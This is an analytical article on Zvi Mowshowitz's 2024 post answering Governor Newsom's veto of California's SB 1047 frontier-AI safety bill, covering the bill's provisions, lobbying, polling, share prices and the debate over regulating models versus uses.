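# Zvi Mowshowitz's "Newsom Vetoes SB 1047" (2024)

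## The bill, the veto message and the post

"Newsom Vetoes SB 1047" is a long blog post that Zvi Mowshowitz published on 1 October 2024, two days after Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have imposed legal duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, had introduced it that February. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, answers the governor's veto message paragraph by paragraph and then argues that the kind of regulation Newsom seemed to prefer would cost more and provide less protection.

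Mowshowitz writes the Substack newsletter "Don't Worry About the Vase", much of it about AI, and he had followed the bill closely. In May 2024 he answered what he took to be misreadings of an early version and proposed two fixes in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, an article for the magazine Asterisk. In August he went through the amended text clause by clause in *Guide to SB 1047* and called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get".

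### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to very few models. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 calculations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Fine-tuning means adjusting a finished model by training it on further data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 calculations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on a developer's duties.

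This second rule met one of Mowshowitz's complaints from May. The early version let someone add unlimited training to an existing model while the original developer stayed responsible for the result. Mowshowitz had suggested a cut-off at 25% of the original computing power or 10^26 calculations, whichever was lower, and for a model just over the compute threshold that comes out close to the figure the legislature chose. Below the cut-off, as Mowshowitz read the bill, the original developer remained responsible. (The drafting is less tidy than that. The clause on smaller fine-tunes mentions only those costing *more* than $10 million, so on a literal reading the cheapest ones fall under neither rule.)

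From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have reset the compute thresholds every year, while the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation. Mowshowitz reasoned that, because computing gets cheaper, 10^26 calculations would soon cost less than $100 million. After that, the dollar figure would decide which models the law covered, and the agency would be able to narrow the law's reach but not widen it.

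The duties all concerned "critical harm", which meant any of four things:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, where the conduct would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
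- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than covered models. Mowshowitz's other proposed fix was to include covered models already known to be safe among those sources, because access to such models would soon be common, but the legislature left them out.

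Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and tampering, build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. The shutdown requirement covered only the training run and copies under the developer's control. A company that had released an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would not have had to shut down copies on other people's machines. Mowshowitz complained that defenders of open models got this wrong when they said they could not comply.

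The developer had to write the protocol, describing its protections, its tests for the risk of critical harm and the conditions under which it would shut a model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer then had to publish a copy, redacting only what public safety, trade secrets or confidentiality law required, and give the state Attorney General the full version on request.

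Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records good enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and take "reasonable care" over safeguards. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, means doing what a sensible developer would do, not guaranteeing safety. A court would weigh the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

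The bill also set duties that continued after a model's release. From 2026, it required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted report. It also required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance. It gave the developer 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model acting unprompted in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

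The Attorney General would have enforced the bill in civil court. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines would have been about $10 million and $30 million, plus damages. The Attorney General could also have sought an injunction before any harm occurred.

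The bill also required operators of very large computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough capacity to train a covered model, record the customer's business purpose and means of payment, and be able to cut off the customer's access. Employees of covered developers, including contractors and unpaid advisers on critical-harm risk, could take concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner without retaliation, even about a model too small for the law to cover. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, five chosen by the governor, would approve the state's thresholds, audit rules and guidance. The bill also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but only if a later budget funded it.

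Parts of the bill were milder than the version that had alarmed the industry in the spring. According to Mowshowitz, the main changes in August replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with reasonable care, removed the penalties for perjury and a planned Frontier Model Division, and made civil fines depend on actual harm or imminent risk. Many of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

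Published counts of the votes on SB 1047 differ. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), the official record, lists 48 members in favour and 16 against on 28 August. CalMatters (2024), a news site, reported 48–15, and a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave 49–15. The Senate first passed the bill in May, before the August amendments, by 32–1 according to CalMatters. It accepted the Assembly's changes on 29 August, and secondary sources give that count as 29–9 or 30–9.

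### A light bill or a sweeping one

Mowshowitz describes the bill as mostly a demand to "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill, called it sweeping and listed provisions that hardly anyone had debated. Mowshowitz quotes Ball with approval on other points.

The California Legislature's text contains clauses that a reader of the public argument might never have heard of. One voids any contract term a developer uses to try to pass its liability on to customers. Another tells courts to disregard corporate structure and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they structured themselves to escape liability and that structure would frustrate recovery. Neither clause appears in the short summary that opens Mowshowitz's guide or in the list of lesser clauses that follows it.

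A third clause, which matters more, barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. A company could therefore publish a protocol, follow it fully and still break the law. The measures in the protocol also had to satisfy the duty of reasonable care. Mowshowitz knew this, since he says elsewhere in the post that the bill restricts release based on whether a model is safe, which goes well beyond requiring a plan.

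Mowshowitz has the stronger argument on the bill's reach, though. The bill created no licence, and developers did not need official approval to train or release a model. In May he estimated that the early version would affect Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and perhaps Meta. He also argued in the guide that a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe would already face ruinous lawsuits under existing law, and that SB 1047 mainly added transparency. That is fair about damages, but the state could also have sought an injunction before any harm was done, which the guide mentions as a way to get an unreasonable safety plan fixed. "Light" is about right for the number of companies affected and for their freedom in writing their plans. But Mowshowitz's one-line version is too short to describe what those companies would have had to do, and Ball was right to object.

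### The veto message

Newsom (2024) began by summarizing the bill. He wrote that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and that he took the responsibility to regulate them seriously. He praised the "thoughtful" AI bills the legislature had sent him that year, on subjects such as deepfakes, privacy and workforce disruption.

Newsom then made his main objection, that SB 1047 regulated models according to their cost and the amount of computation behind them rather than their actual risks. By looking only at the most expensive models, he argued, the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out equally dangerous or worse. This describes the bill's scope accurately, and it would have remained accurate because the $100 million figure was fixed, so no agency could have extended the duties to a cheap but dangerous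 model without a new law. Newsom ended the same sentence with a worry about curtailing innovation, thus faulting the bill both for covering too little and for burdening too much. Mowshowitz did not believe that the first complaint was sincere.

Newsom next objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The duties did attach to the model whatever its later use, but they fell on the developer. A shop that used somebody else's covered model to answer customers would have had no duties under the bill.

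Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. He called for safety protocols, proactive guardrails and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors, which were close to the measures in the bill he was vetoing. But he would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not explain the phrase, but presumably he meant evidence about how fast capabilities are growing, and in what direction.

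Newsom also rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, but that it had to be based on evidence and science. As examples, he cited guidance being prepared by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body; risk analyses of critical infrastructure that he had ordered from state agencies in 2023; and more than a dozen AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days. The first example is odd in a veto message, since SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the institute's guidance and the state's audit rules to be consistent with it. He ended by promising to work with the legislature, federal partners and outside experts on a way forward, "including legislation and regulation".

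Mowshowitz quotes an announcement from the governor's office that named some of those experts: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had recently founded an AI startup; Tino Cuéllar, a member of a National Academy of Sciences committee on the ethics of computing; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They were to help the state develop guardrails for generative AI. Their report came out the following year. Newsom also ordered state agencies to widen their assessment of possible catastrophic events.

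### How the post is built

Mowshowitz reprints Newsom's whole veto message and comments after nearly every paragraph. Some comments are a single mocking line, like the one on Newsom's explanation of why California leads in AI. Others run to several paragraphs, especially his reply to the "false sense of security" argument. But he grants that Newsom's opening summary of the bill is technically correct, and he agrees that the key question is whether to regulate large models or particular uses. He also believes Newsom that more AI laws are coming.

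Mowshowitz then argues, under headings that mostly state his conclusions, that Newsom's explanation does not make sense, that use-based regulation would be terrible for everyone, and that it would not prevent existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. He makes much of this argument by quoting and answering other people's posts on X, so readers have to keep track of who is speaking. The post then has shorter sections on whether Newsom might change his mind, the timing of the veto, a poll, share prices and the AI bills that Newsom did sign. It also quotes in full Wiener's statement on the veto and a conciliatory one from Jack Clark of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz considers the right thing for Clark to say but declines to imitate.

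Most of the forecasts are in the last part, "Paths Forward". Mowshowitz warns the bill's opponents that they will regret losing a law that would have exempted nearly all of them. He tells his own side not to treat a bill's destructiveness as a reason to back it, and he asks both sides to return to rules based on compute and frontier models "before something far worse fills the void". He thinks they have little time, because most people on either side of the argument are still optimistic about technology and wary of heavy regulation, and he expects that to change once the wider public and the ordinary political parties take an interest.

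## Why Mowshowitz did not believe the stated reason

Mowshowitz mainly challenges Newsom's objection, in the veto message, that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. If that were the real reason for the veto, Newsom should have been more likely to sign the same bill with a lower size threshold, or with none. Mowshowitz thinks he clearly would not have been, and that a broader bill would have had even less chance. He concludes that narrow coverage cannot be why Newsom vetoed the bill.

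Mowshowitz points out that twelve days before the veto, Newsom had publicly warned of the bill's "chilling effect". Mowshowitz takes this to mean its effect on "the little guy", yet Newsom was now objecting that the little guy was exempt. Mowshowitz also argues that if Newsom wanted a wider bill, he had months to ask for one. Wiener made the same complaint in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, saying he would have welcomed this input while there was still time to change the text.

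Wiener is not a neutral witness, but Newsom did sometimes ask for changes to bills. The day before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced his veto of a bill on driverless trucks and said he had offered several amendments without success, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He made no such claim about SB 1047.

Mowshowitz proposes three other possible reasons for the veto and says more than one may have applied: Newsom worried about the effect on industry and innovation, the industry lobbied him successfully, or he did what he thought would help him become president. The first is a respectable reason for a veto, and Mowshowitz grants that Newsom may honestly have thought the bill harmful. Kelsey Piper, a journalist he quotes, goes further and says that Newsom was in the pocket of lobbyists. The thought experiment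 about a broader bill is not enough to establish her claim, because it is evidence against the stated reason but does not show which of the other explanations is right.

### The "chilling effect"

Newsom made the remark on 17 September at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference in San Francisco, while on stage with the software company's chief executive, Marc Benioff. Fortune (2024) quoted him as worried about "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". That is a narrower concern than "the little guy". Open source in this debate mostly meant open-weight models, and the most prominent company releasing large ones was Meta. An exemption for small developers would not have helped Meta or protected a startup that depended on Meta's models. Newsom could therefore worry about open models in mid-September and about dangerous small models at the end of the month without contradicting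 himself.

Mowshowitz's paraphrase has some basis. Opponents had used the same phrase in an open letter to Newsom, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, warning of a chilling effect on small businesses and AI investment. It is unclear whether Newsom had their letter in mind.

Newsom had named open source as a particular concern, but he did not mention it in his veto message. Mowshowitz does not note this omission, which is better evidence for his suspicion than the supposed reversal about small developers.

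Other remarks Newsom made in the same talk count against Mowshowitz's view. Bloomberg, in *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024), reported that Newsom was weighing which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and that he called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical". He repeated both ideas in the veto message, where he asked for evidence and praised laws aimed at specific, known risks. So he did not invent all of his reasoning after the fact.

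### Lobbying and motive

Much of the campaign against the bill is on the public record. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which held investments in nearly 100 AI developers, wrote to Wiener on 2 August that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and push companies out of California. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm and one of the bill's loudest critics, told Fortune (2024) in December that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias. Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that OpenAI wanted the federal government to set the rules.

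Google lobbied hard against SB 1047, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece supporting the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, released an AI-generated rock song calling for a veto, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*.

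Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor whom Newsom later chose as an adviser, argued in Fortune that the bill would harm American innovation. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which told the supporters' side using anonymous sources, quoted a complaint that neither Fortune nor the politicians who cited Li had mentioned that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup.

One of those politicians was Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, whose district is in San Francisco. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Newsom and personally urged state legislators to reject the bill, according to Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). Dean Ball thought federal politicians had a legitimate interest in a bill with national reach, but he could not name one who had supported it.

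The opponents also had money and access. Politico reported that they hired prominent lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to Newsom, and Transformer described Jason Kinney, a lobbyist for Andreessen Horowitz, as a Newsom confidant. According to the Los Angeles Times, Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2024, on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Ron Conway, an investor who fought the bill, had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall attempt.

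None of this establishes why Newsom vetoed the bill. Conway had also supported Wiener, who wrote it, so his donations did not always win agreement. Newsom had signed laws that the industry disliked, including one that year against addictive social media feeds for children. He had also twice vetoed bills requiring human operators in driverless trucks. For years he had spoken about keeping California ahead in technology, an industry whose booms and busts drive the state's income tax revenue. He may already have been inclined to veto SB 1047 before anyone lobbied him.

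The best evidence that persuasion mattered is Newsom's remark to the Los Angeles Times that, with a bill like this one, "it depends on who the last person on the call was". That is an odd admission for a governor, though it could mean he was undecided as easily as it could mean he was captured.

There is less evidence that presidential ambition motivated the veto. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors would be a frightening prospect for anyone planning a run within four to eight years. She was describing an incentive, not reporting anything Newsom had said or done. A spokesman for Newsom said the governor rejected the idea that he had to be the industry's friend or its enemy.

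### False claims and a fair objection

Mowshowitz accuses the bill's opponents of lying about it. If they did, Newsom could have vetoed the bill out of an honest mistake, a possibility Mowshowitz mentions. Two days before the veto, Brookings, in *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), went through four claims:

- **Certainty.** Critics said developers would have to prove or guarantee that no use of a model could cause catastrophe. The version they were attacking asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty.
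- **Prison.** Y Combinator, a startup investor, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Perjury in California requires a person to state something knowing it to be false, so a mistaken forecast would not have qualified.
- **Shutdown.** Li said that the "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI because developers cannot control models after releasing them. Brookings found this one harder to judge. An amendment in June had limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, but another clause still referred to "a covered model" without that limit. The legislature fixed the wording in August.
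- **Small developers.** Li, the Chamber of Progress and Andreessen Horowitz all described burdens on startups or individual programmers whom the thresholds would have exempted.

Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that the bill reached the fine-tuning of models "regardless of training costs". The clause the firm quoted had no dollar figure at that stage, but it applied only to fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations. To show that this threshold was already within reach, the firm listed three existing models above it: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. But those were among the largest complete training runs in the world, by three of the richest developers, while the clause covered further training on top of such a run.

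The firm was more careful about perjury. It accepted that the offence requires wilful falsehood, but argued that officers would still fear signing sworn statements about risks nobody knew how to measure. That was a reasonable worry about the bill's early August text, before the legislature removed the penalty.

The opponents' best argument concerned open-weight models, and it still applied after all the amendments. A company can watch for misuse and withdraw access when it runs a model on its own servers, but not once it has published the model's parameters. Anyone who downloads them can also train the safeguards away. Brookings cites a case in which this took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. Once such a model is capable enough to help with a mass-casualty attack, a jury might well decide that publishing it was a failure of reasonable care, even without any duty to shut down copies on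 other people's computers.

Ball developed this point with two law professors on a Lawfare podcast, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). He credited the drafters with exempting open models from the shutdown rule, but he could not see how the bill would be compatible with open versions of the far more capable systems he expected in three or four years. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call (2024) that the wording would probably have shut out companies, academics and nonprofits that build on open source.

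A supporter can answer that the bill was meant to stop the release of any model that would help someone kill thousands of people. Brookings adds that existing negligence law may already require similar care, in which case the bill would have changed less than either side supposed. The remaining disagreement is about how soon open models will become that dangerous and how much competition and research is worth giving up in the meantime. Ball thought much of the quarrel over SB 1047 came from different forecasts of this kind. Newsom could have given this as his reason for the veto.

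### Pelosi's thanks, and more generous readings

Less than an hour after the veto, Pelosi thanked Newsom on X for helping to enable "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate", even though Newsom had just faulted the bill for leaving small models out. Mowshowitz enjoys the contradiction and quotes the researcher Miles Brundage, who observed that California's Democrats did not seem to be trying very hard to coordinate.

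Pelosi praised the veto for nearly the opposite of its stated reason. Her post is evidence of how she understood the decision, or wanted others to understand it, but it doesn't settle what Newsom believed. Mowshowitz also overreaches when he claims in this part's heading that Newsom wants to regulate small entrepreneurs and academia. Newsom wrote about small *models*, which large companies also make, and a law on small models used in hospitals or power grids need not affect a university laboratory.

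Some who did not support the bill also doubted the veto message. Alan Rozenshtein, who had written against state regulation of this kind with Ball, called the message "extremely puzzling" on the Lawfare podcast and recommended Mowshowitz's post on its incoherence. Ball agreed that it contained many contradictions. But in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional the day after the veto, he believed one part of it, that Newsom intended to regulate AI further. Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills that session. Mowshowitz accepts this part of the message too, so the two men are closer on Newsom's intentions than the post's tone suggests.

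Most of the contradiction disappears if the message is read as a request for a different bill, limited to high-risk uses of AI, which is how Brice read it. An anonymous supporter quoted by Astral Codex Ten similarly thought Newsom wanted to regulate applications and leave models alone. On this reading, both of Newsom's complaints follow from the view that model size is the wrong thing to measure, because a size threshold burdens large models doing harmless work and misses small ones doing dangerous work.

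This reading weakens Mowshowitz's thought experiment, because a bill with a lower threshold would have covered more models but still sorted them by size. A fairer test would be whether Newsom would have signed a similarly demanding bill about high-risk uses, and he had no such bill before him in September 2024. The doubt about sorting by size also had some recent support from OpenAI's o1 models, released in the middle of that month. These models improve their answers by doing more computation while responding, and Ball pointed out that they led the benchmarks while apparently falling below the bill's threshold.

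Mowshowitz anticipates this interpretation. He writes that Newsom's central point, restricting uses instead of models, is merely wrong, and he reserves the word "nonsense" for the idea that large developers should not have to publish safety plans because small ones would not. He is right about the latter, since a governor who thought the bill incomplete could have signed it and asked for more later. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Michael Cohen suggested starting with rules on bigger models and then amending the bill to cover more. Newsom may well have preferred rules on uses, but that does not explain why he preferred no rule on frontier models to a partial one. The most likely explanation is the worry about industry he had voiced at Dreamforce.

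### A popular bill and a Sunday veto

Public opinion does not explain the veto either. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI oversight, had been polling Californians on SB 1047, and critics complained that its questions favoured the bill. Its director, Daniel Colson, then wrote new questions with Ball. The main question described the bill's requirements and included both the opponents' warning about open source and the concentration of power and the supporters' warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

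| | July 2024 | September 2024, worded with Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 59% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 25% |
| Democrats in favour | 71% | 68% |
| Independents in favour | 51% | 58% |
| Republicans in favour | 44% | 53% |
| Sample | 1,000 voters | 1,018 likely voters |
| Dates | 9 July | 13–14 September |
| Margin of error | ±5.2 points | ±3.5 points |

The September figures come from AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, and the July figures come from AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* and the full AIPI (2024) results. The bill's lead barely changed, from 39 points in July to 37 in September. Mowshowitz reasonably takes this as a sign that AIPI's own wording had not distorted the July result much.

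The support was soft, however. When AIPI named prominent people and groups on each side, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics. An earlier poll, published in August by opponents who warned in the question of companies leaving the state, found 28% in favour and 46% against. Astral Codex Ten called the opponents' polling biased, with reason, but such a large swing with the wording suggests that most people had not thought about the bill before being polled. AIPI itself says AI is less salient than other political issues. Mowshowitz calls this objection "highly valid", and he notes Ball's view that a bill's popularity does not settle whether it is good.

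Mowshowitz still uses the poll to explain the timing. Ball had guessed that Newsom announced the veto during a San Francisco 49ers game so that few people would notice, and Mowshowitz adds that Newsom wanted a quiet veto because the bill was popular. The news did come out on a Sunday afternoon, and Fortune had Brice's report online by 3:26 pm California time. But the deadline for signing or vetoing bills was the next day, which is a simpler explanation for deciding that weekend. Newsom also announced his panel of experts the same day, which someone hoping to avoid attention would not do. And if few voters cared about the bill, he had little reason to hide the veto from them.

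### What share prices can show

Mowshowitz also uses share prices to test whether SB 1047 threatened the industry. If it did, he argues, shares in companies such as Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, should have risen when the bill's chances fell. On 17 September, the odds of Newsom signing it dropped from 46% to 20% on the betting site Polymarket. Mowshowitz saw nothing unusual in share prices that day or on Monday 30 September, the first trading day after the veto. He concludes that the market's reaction, especially Nvidia's, is incompatible with the bill substantially affecting AI in general.

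He was looking at the wrong day, because the governor's office had scheduled the talk for 3 pm in San Francisco (*Governor Newsom Fireside Chat with Salesforce Chair & CEO Marc Benioff*, 2024). That was 6 pm in New York, two hours after the stock market had closed. Investors could react in ordinary trading only on 18 September, when they also had much bigger news to react to, as the Federal Reserve cut interest rates by half a percentage point.

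The test would have been weak even on a quiet day. Suppose the law would reduce Nvidia's value by a fraction *x*. If investors think it has a 46% chance of passing, the share price should already be lower by 0.46*x*. If the chance falls to 20%, the price should rise by 0.26*x*. Nvidia was then worth a little under $3 trillion, so if the law cost it $100 billion, *x* would be about 3.5% and the rise about 0.9%. That would be hard to detect, because Nvidia's shares often moved by 3% in a day that year for no clear reason.

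The law would have had to destroy nearly a quarter of the company's value for the expected rise to reach 6%, twice such an ordinary move. Even if an analyst could halve the noise by subtracting movements in the wider market, the smallest detectable loss would still be around 12%, and Mowshowitz only looked at price charts.

The veto itself is an even weaker test. If the odds of signing were still 20% on Sunday, the expected rise on Monday was only 0.20*x*. Mowshowitz acknowledges that possible damage to quartz supplies for chipmaking at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, also complicated that day's test.

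Ball thought the veto had been obvious since Dreamforce, and that too few people were trading on the prediction markets for their odds to mean much. Mowshowitz asks why, if it was so obvious, nobody bet on a veto and took the easy profit. The lack of trading is a reasonable answer, because there was little money to be made in such a small market. If professional investors had never put the chance of signing as high as 46%, the expected jump in share prices would be even smaller.

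The choice of companies also limits the test. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers the bill was most likely to cover, were not publicly traded, and neither were the startups that Andreessen Horowitz said it was defending. The law would have hurt Nvidia only if it reduced total spending on chips. Nvidia's share price can therefore show that investors did not expect SB 1047 to cripple AI development as a whole. It could not show whether they expected California to lose its dominance in AI, as Newsom had told the Dreamforce audience he feared, because a developer who left for Texas would have kept buying the same chips.

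## Regulating models or regulating uses

Even if Newsom meant what he wrote and wanted rules on risky uses of AI instead of on large models, Mowshowitz thinks such rules would be a mistake. He argues that they would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe and would cost far more than SB 1047.

### Who can act in time

Use-based regulation mostly puts duties on deployers, the people and organisations that use a model in a product or a decision. Mowshowitz objects that a general model can quickly be turned to any purpose, and that the people who most need stopping, such as rival governments, hackers and terrorists, would ignore rules about purposes. Nobody could fine a model that had escaped human control, or take back a model's weights (its trained parameters) once the developer had published them. He concludes that only the developer can prevent the damage without "massive intrusions into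 everything", and only by acting before release.

Much of this argument holds even for a reader who doubts that AI will ever escape human control, because it requires only a criminal who can download a model. But it does assume that some model will be dangerous enough to justify regulating it.

Mowshowitz predicts that regulating uses would create a "long and ever growing list" of things that deployers must ensure an AI does or doesn't do. He expects the list to fill up with minor harms that worry California's politicians, worded vaguely enough for officials to interpret more broadly later. Many of the requirements would be absolute, whereas SB 1047 required reasonable care. He expects small companies and academics, whom SB 1047 exempted, to suffer most. The rules would also cover open models, since anyone who posts one for download makes it available in California.

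### One model, three users

A hypothetical case shows how the two approaches differ. A company trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations, at a computing cost of $200 million, and publishes the weights in 2026. A clinic downloads the model to write to its patients, a school downloads it to help place pupils in classes, and a criminal group downloads it to plan an attack on a power grid.

The table compares SB 1047 with two rules on uses. The first is AB 3030, a law Newsom signed in 2024 that covers health care providers who use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. According to the National Law Review, it requires a disclaimer that AI wrote the message and instructions for reaching a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The second is a hypothetical rule that requires a written risk assessment before anyone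 uses AI for an important purpose in health care or education.

| | Under SB 1047 | Under the rules on uses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Before training: security, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol. Before release: tests, safeguards and no release at an unreasonable risk. Afterwards: yearly reviews, audits and compliance statements, and incident reports within 72 hours | No safety duty, unless it uses the model for one of these purposes itself |
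| Clinic | None | Before use: a risk assessment. With each message that no licensed or certified provider has reviewed: the disclaimer and instructions |
| School | None | Before use: a risk assessment |
| Criminal group | None; ordinary criminal law applies | None that it will obey; ordinary criminal law applies |

Under the rules on uses, the clinic and the school do paperwork, but the group does not. The police can enforce the law against the group only if they find it, which may be after the attack.

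SB 1047 would have required the developer to consider the group before releasing the weights. The developer's safety protocol would have had to explain how testing accounted for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. If a copy without safeguards posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not have released the weights. If it released them carelessly and the attack followed, the state could have sought damages and a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation.

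That protection has a drawback, which Mowshowitz hardly discusses. A developer cannot publish weights for clinics and schools alone, so withholding them from the criminal group means withholding them from everyone. The clinic might still be able to use the model on the developer's servers, but it would then have to send its patients' data to another company.

The table also shows a mistake in the post. Mowshowitz writes that the bill only governed whether a model was safe to release, and that after release "you're in the clear". He was answering Newsom's complaint about "basic functions", and he was right that no later use of the model needed further approval. But the developer would still have owed the state a compliance statement within 30 days of release and another every year while the model remained in public use. For an open-weight model, the yearly statements might have continued indefinitely,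 since the developer could not withdraw other people's copies. The state could also have fined a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to critical harm, as Mowshowitz had explained in his own guide to the bill, and most such harm would come after release.

### Models as computer chips

Timothy Lee, a journalist, argues the other side in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024). He imagines a legislator in 1984 who foresees that people will use computer chips to detonate bombs remotely, hide cameras in locker rooms and send spam. The legislator therefore requires chip makers such as Intel to test every new chip and certify that they have taken reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lee thinks this would be absurd, because safety is not a property of chips. The same image sensor can go into an ordinary phone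 or a spy camera.

Lee argues that AI models are similar. Nobody sells a bare model to consumers; someone first builds it into a chatbot, a diagnostic tool or a self-driving car. A regulator needs to know what the whole system can do in the physical world, who its customers are and whether a human checks its decisions. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every harmful use. Lee would rather legislators ask narrower questions, such as whether hiring software discriminates or whether apps that generate fake nude images should be legal.

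Lee accepts that SB 1047 was light in some ways and that rules on finished systems could be stricter. His main complaint is that the bill came "pretty close" to banning large open-weight models, because others can strip out a model's safeguards and the bill would have held the original developer responsible. He imagines Meta's lawyers deciding that releasing such a model was too risky.

That claim is too strong for the models of 2024, since a developer could have released any model that did not pose an unreasonable risk. It is more plausible as a forecast about much more capable models, and it matches Ball's forecast.

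The chip analogy works well for hiring or self-driving cars, where the same model can be harmless in one product and harmful in another, but it works badly for the harms that SB 1047 covered. A model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon brings that ability to every system built on it, whereas a chip in a detonator does not teach anyone to build a bomb. Safeguards elsewhere in a system can block the model's guidance, but a criminal who builds his own system will leave them out.

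One reader of Understanding AI replied that rules on finished systems might come too late, because people can easily modify, copy and hide an open-weight model once it is released, and thieves can steal a closed one. The reader wrote that regulating systems is enough if AI will only ever be as dangerous as computer chips, but that its components need controls more like those on fissile material if it may become as dangerous as nuclear weapons. The underlying disagreement is about how dangerous models will become.

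Lee thought the bill might have worked if Wiener had confined it to proprietary models. Mowshowitz calls that kind of proposal "Looney Tunes" because it would require safety from developers who keep control of their models and nothing from those who give it up. Lee has a practical reason for the distinction, since only developers who keep control can maintain safeguards after release, but his exemption would cover the releases that nobody can reverse.

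In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, John Bailey (2024) of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes a different comparison. He likens the bill's liability rules to penalising carmakers for accidents involving their cars. Carmakers are already liable for accidents caused by defective designs, and they have to meet safety standards before they sell a car, so the bill's supporters could use the same comparison. Bailey also thinks strong models are the best defence against misuse. He is more persuasive when he argues that slowing AI down could lead to deaths by delaying drug discovery and treatments for rare diseases. But rules on medical uses would delay those advances more directly than a duty to write and follow a safety plan.

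### Small models and compute thresholds

Newsom's warning that small models might be as dangerous as large ones deserved a better answer than Mowshowitz gave. He quotes a post by Ashwinee Panda, who called the warning "remarkably prescient" because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Panda expected dangerous abilities to appear in small models as more people copied the technique. Mowshowitz doesn't respond to this argument, only to another poster's prediction that SB 1047 would come back stronger.

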